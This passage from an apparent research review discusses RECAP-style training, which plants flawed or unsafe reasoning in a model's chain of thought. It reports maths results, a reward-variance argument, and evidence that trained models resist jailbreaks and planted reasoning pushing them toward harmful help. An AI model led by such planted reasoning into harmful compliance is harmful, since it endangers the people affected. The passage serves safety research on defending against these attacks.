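Applying RECAP's idea to maths has produced weaker evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on problems with one wrong step planted at the start. It then solved 24% of problems with a planted mistake, compared with 19% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20% before any training. On problems without a planted mistake, both trained versions scored 41%. But the test had only 100 problems, and the standard error of each score is about 4 points,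 so the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, got a clearer result with DSQwen-1.5B. They took 2,147 problems that the model almost always solved, found a rare failed attempt at each, and cut it off at a point from which the model would still reach the right answer about half the time. Training on the full problems raised average accuracy across five test sets from 40.6% to 40.7%, while training the model to continue from the failed openings raised it to 44.5%.

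Their explanation also suggests why planting might help RECAP. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the spread of the rewards is

$$\operatorname{std}(R)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest when $p$ is 0.5. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, nearly all of its attempts earn the same reward, and comparing them teaches it little. The same should apply to harmful requests that a model already refuses almost every time. Planting unsafe reasoning makes some attempts fail, so the model can learn from comparing them with the ones that succeed.

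### Less consistent or more suspicious

RECAP's results don't clearly show whether it reduced consistency pressure in general or only taught models to distrust unsafe reasoning. The trained models also resisted ordinary jailbreaks better, so the training's effect isn't limited to planted text. But a model that had become quicker to notice harmful content, whoever wrote it, would also improve on those tests.

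There are good reasons to suspect that models learned the narrower lesson. All the planted reasoning in RECAP's training supported the wrong decision, and the request alone usually showed which decision was right. A model could therefore earn high rewards by learning to discount reasoning in favor of helping with something plainly harmful, without becoming any less likely to stick to its own earlier statements. The poor results on subtle reasoning fit this account, although reasoning that makes a request seem less serious could also mislead a model that was judging the request afresh.

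Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to a visible first answer only when it was presented as Gemma's own. Running their test on a model trained with RECAP could help to show what the training changes. If RECAP weakens commitment, the model should stick less firmly to a visible first answer, even on questions unrelated to safety. If RECAP only teaches distrust of unsafe reasoning, the model should still stick to its own answer more firmly than to another model's, and by the same margin as before training. Peng and colleagues didn't run such a test.

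The narrower lesson may be more useful for safety. A model that no longer tended to stay consistent with its earlier words might abandon refusals as readily as harmful plans. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to RECAP. It trains a model's internal states to register risk before reasoning begins, and it also reduced the success of several attacks. If early decisions tend to persist, making the first one safe can help keep the rest of the response safe.

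### Abandoning sound reasoning

Training a model to doubt its reasoning could also make it abandon correct reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues tested for this by giving their models correct opening steps. The models trained on failed openings gained less from these steps than models with ordinary training did, apparently because they were more likely to depart from them. The researchers call the trade-off mild, and overall accuracy still rose.

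Needless revision is a problem even without such training. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 competition maths attempts in which DSQwen-32B went from a right answer to a wrong one when allowed to reason for longer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and dropped the correct answer. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five non-reasoning models reviewed their own answers. They made 233 answers better and 342 worse, mostly because they found faults that weren't there.

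Expressing more doubt is a poor goal in itself. Adding "wait" after a planted mistake often helps, but those tests always contained a mistake to find. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* compared 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them correct themselves and admit uncertainty more often. However, admitting uncertainty was often unrelated or negatively related to answering correctly. Well-calibrated confidence was among the best signs that an answer was right.

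Some developers use the training data or the reward to discourage needless revision. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) used 5,000 examples in which a model reviewed a correct answer and kept it, and 5,000 in which it corrected a wrong one. Sel and colleagues' method penalizes needless deletions. Training did not directly penalize the 2024 backtracking models for abandoning a safe opening and then giving another safe answer. They restarted in about half of their answers to harmful requests, although ordinary training left only about 5% of answers unsafe. They almost never restarted on ordinary tasks, so the main drawback was a delay of about a second on the harmful requests.

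RECAP didn't lower the models' scores on ordinary maths problems, and it made them more willing to help with harmless requests. These results are reassuring, but they don't show how a trained model treats sound reasoning planted in its chain of thought. Planting only safe reasoning for harmful requests had disastrous results because the models learned to rely on it. Planting sound reasoning for some of those requests and unsafe reasoning for others would have forced the model to judge each passage by its content, but Peng and colleagues didn't try this.
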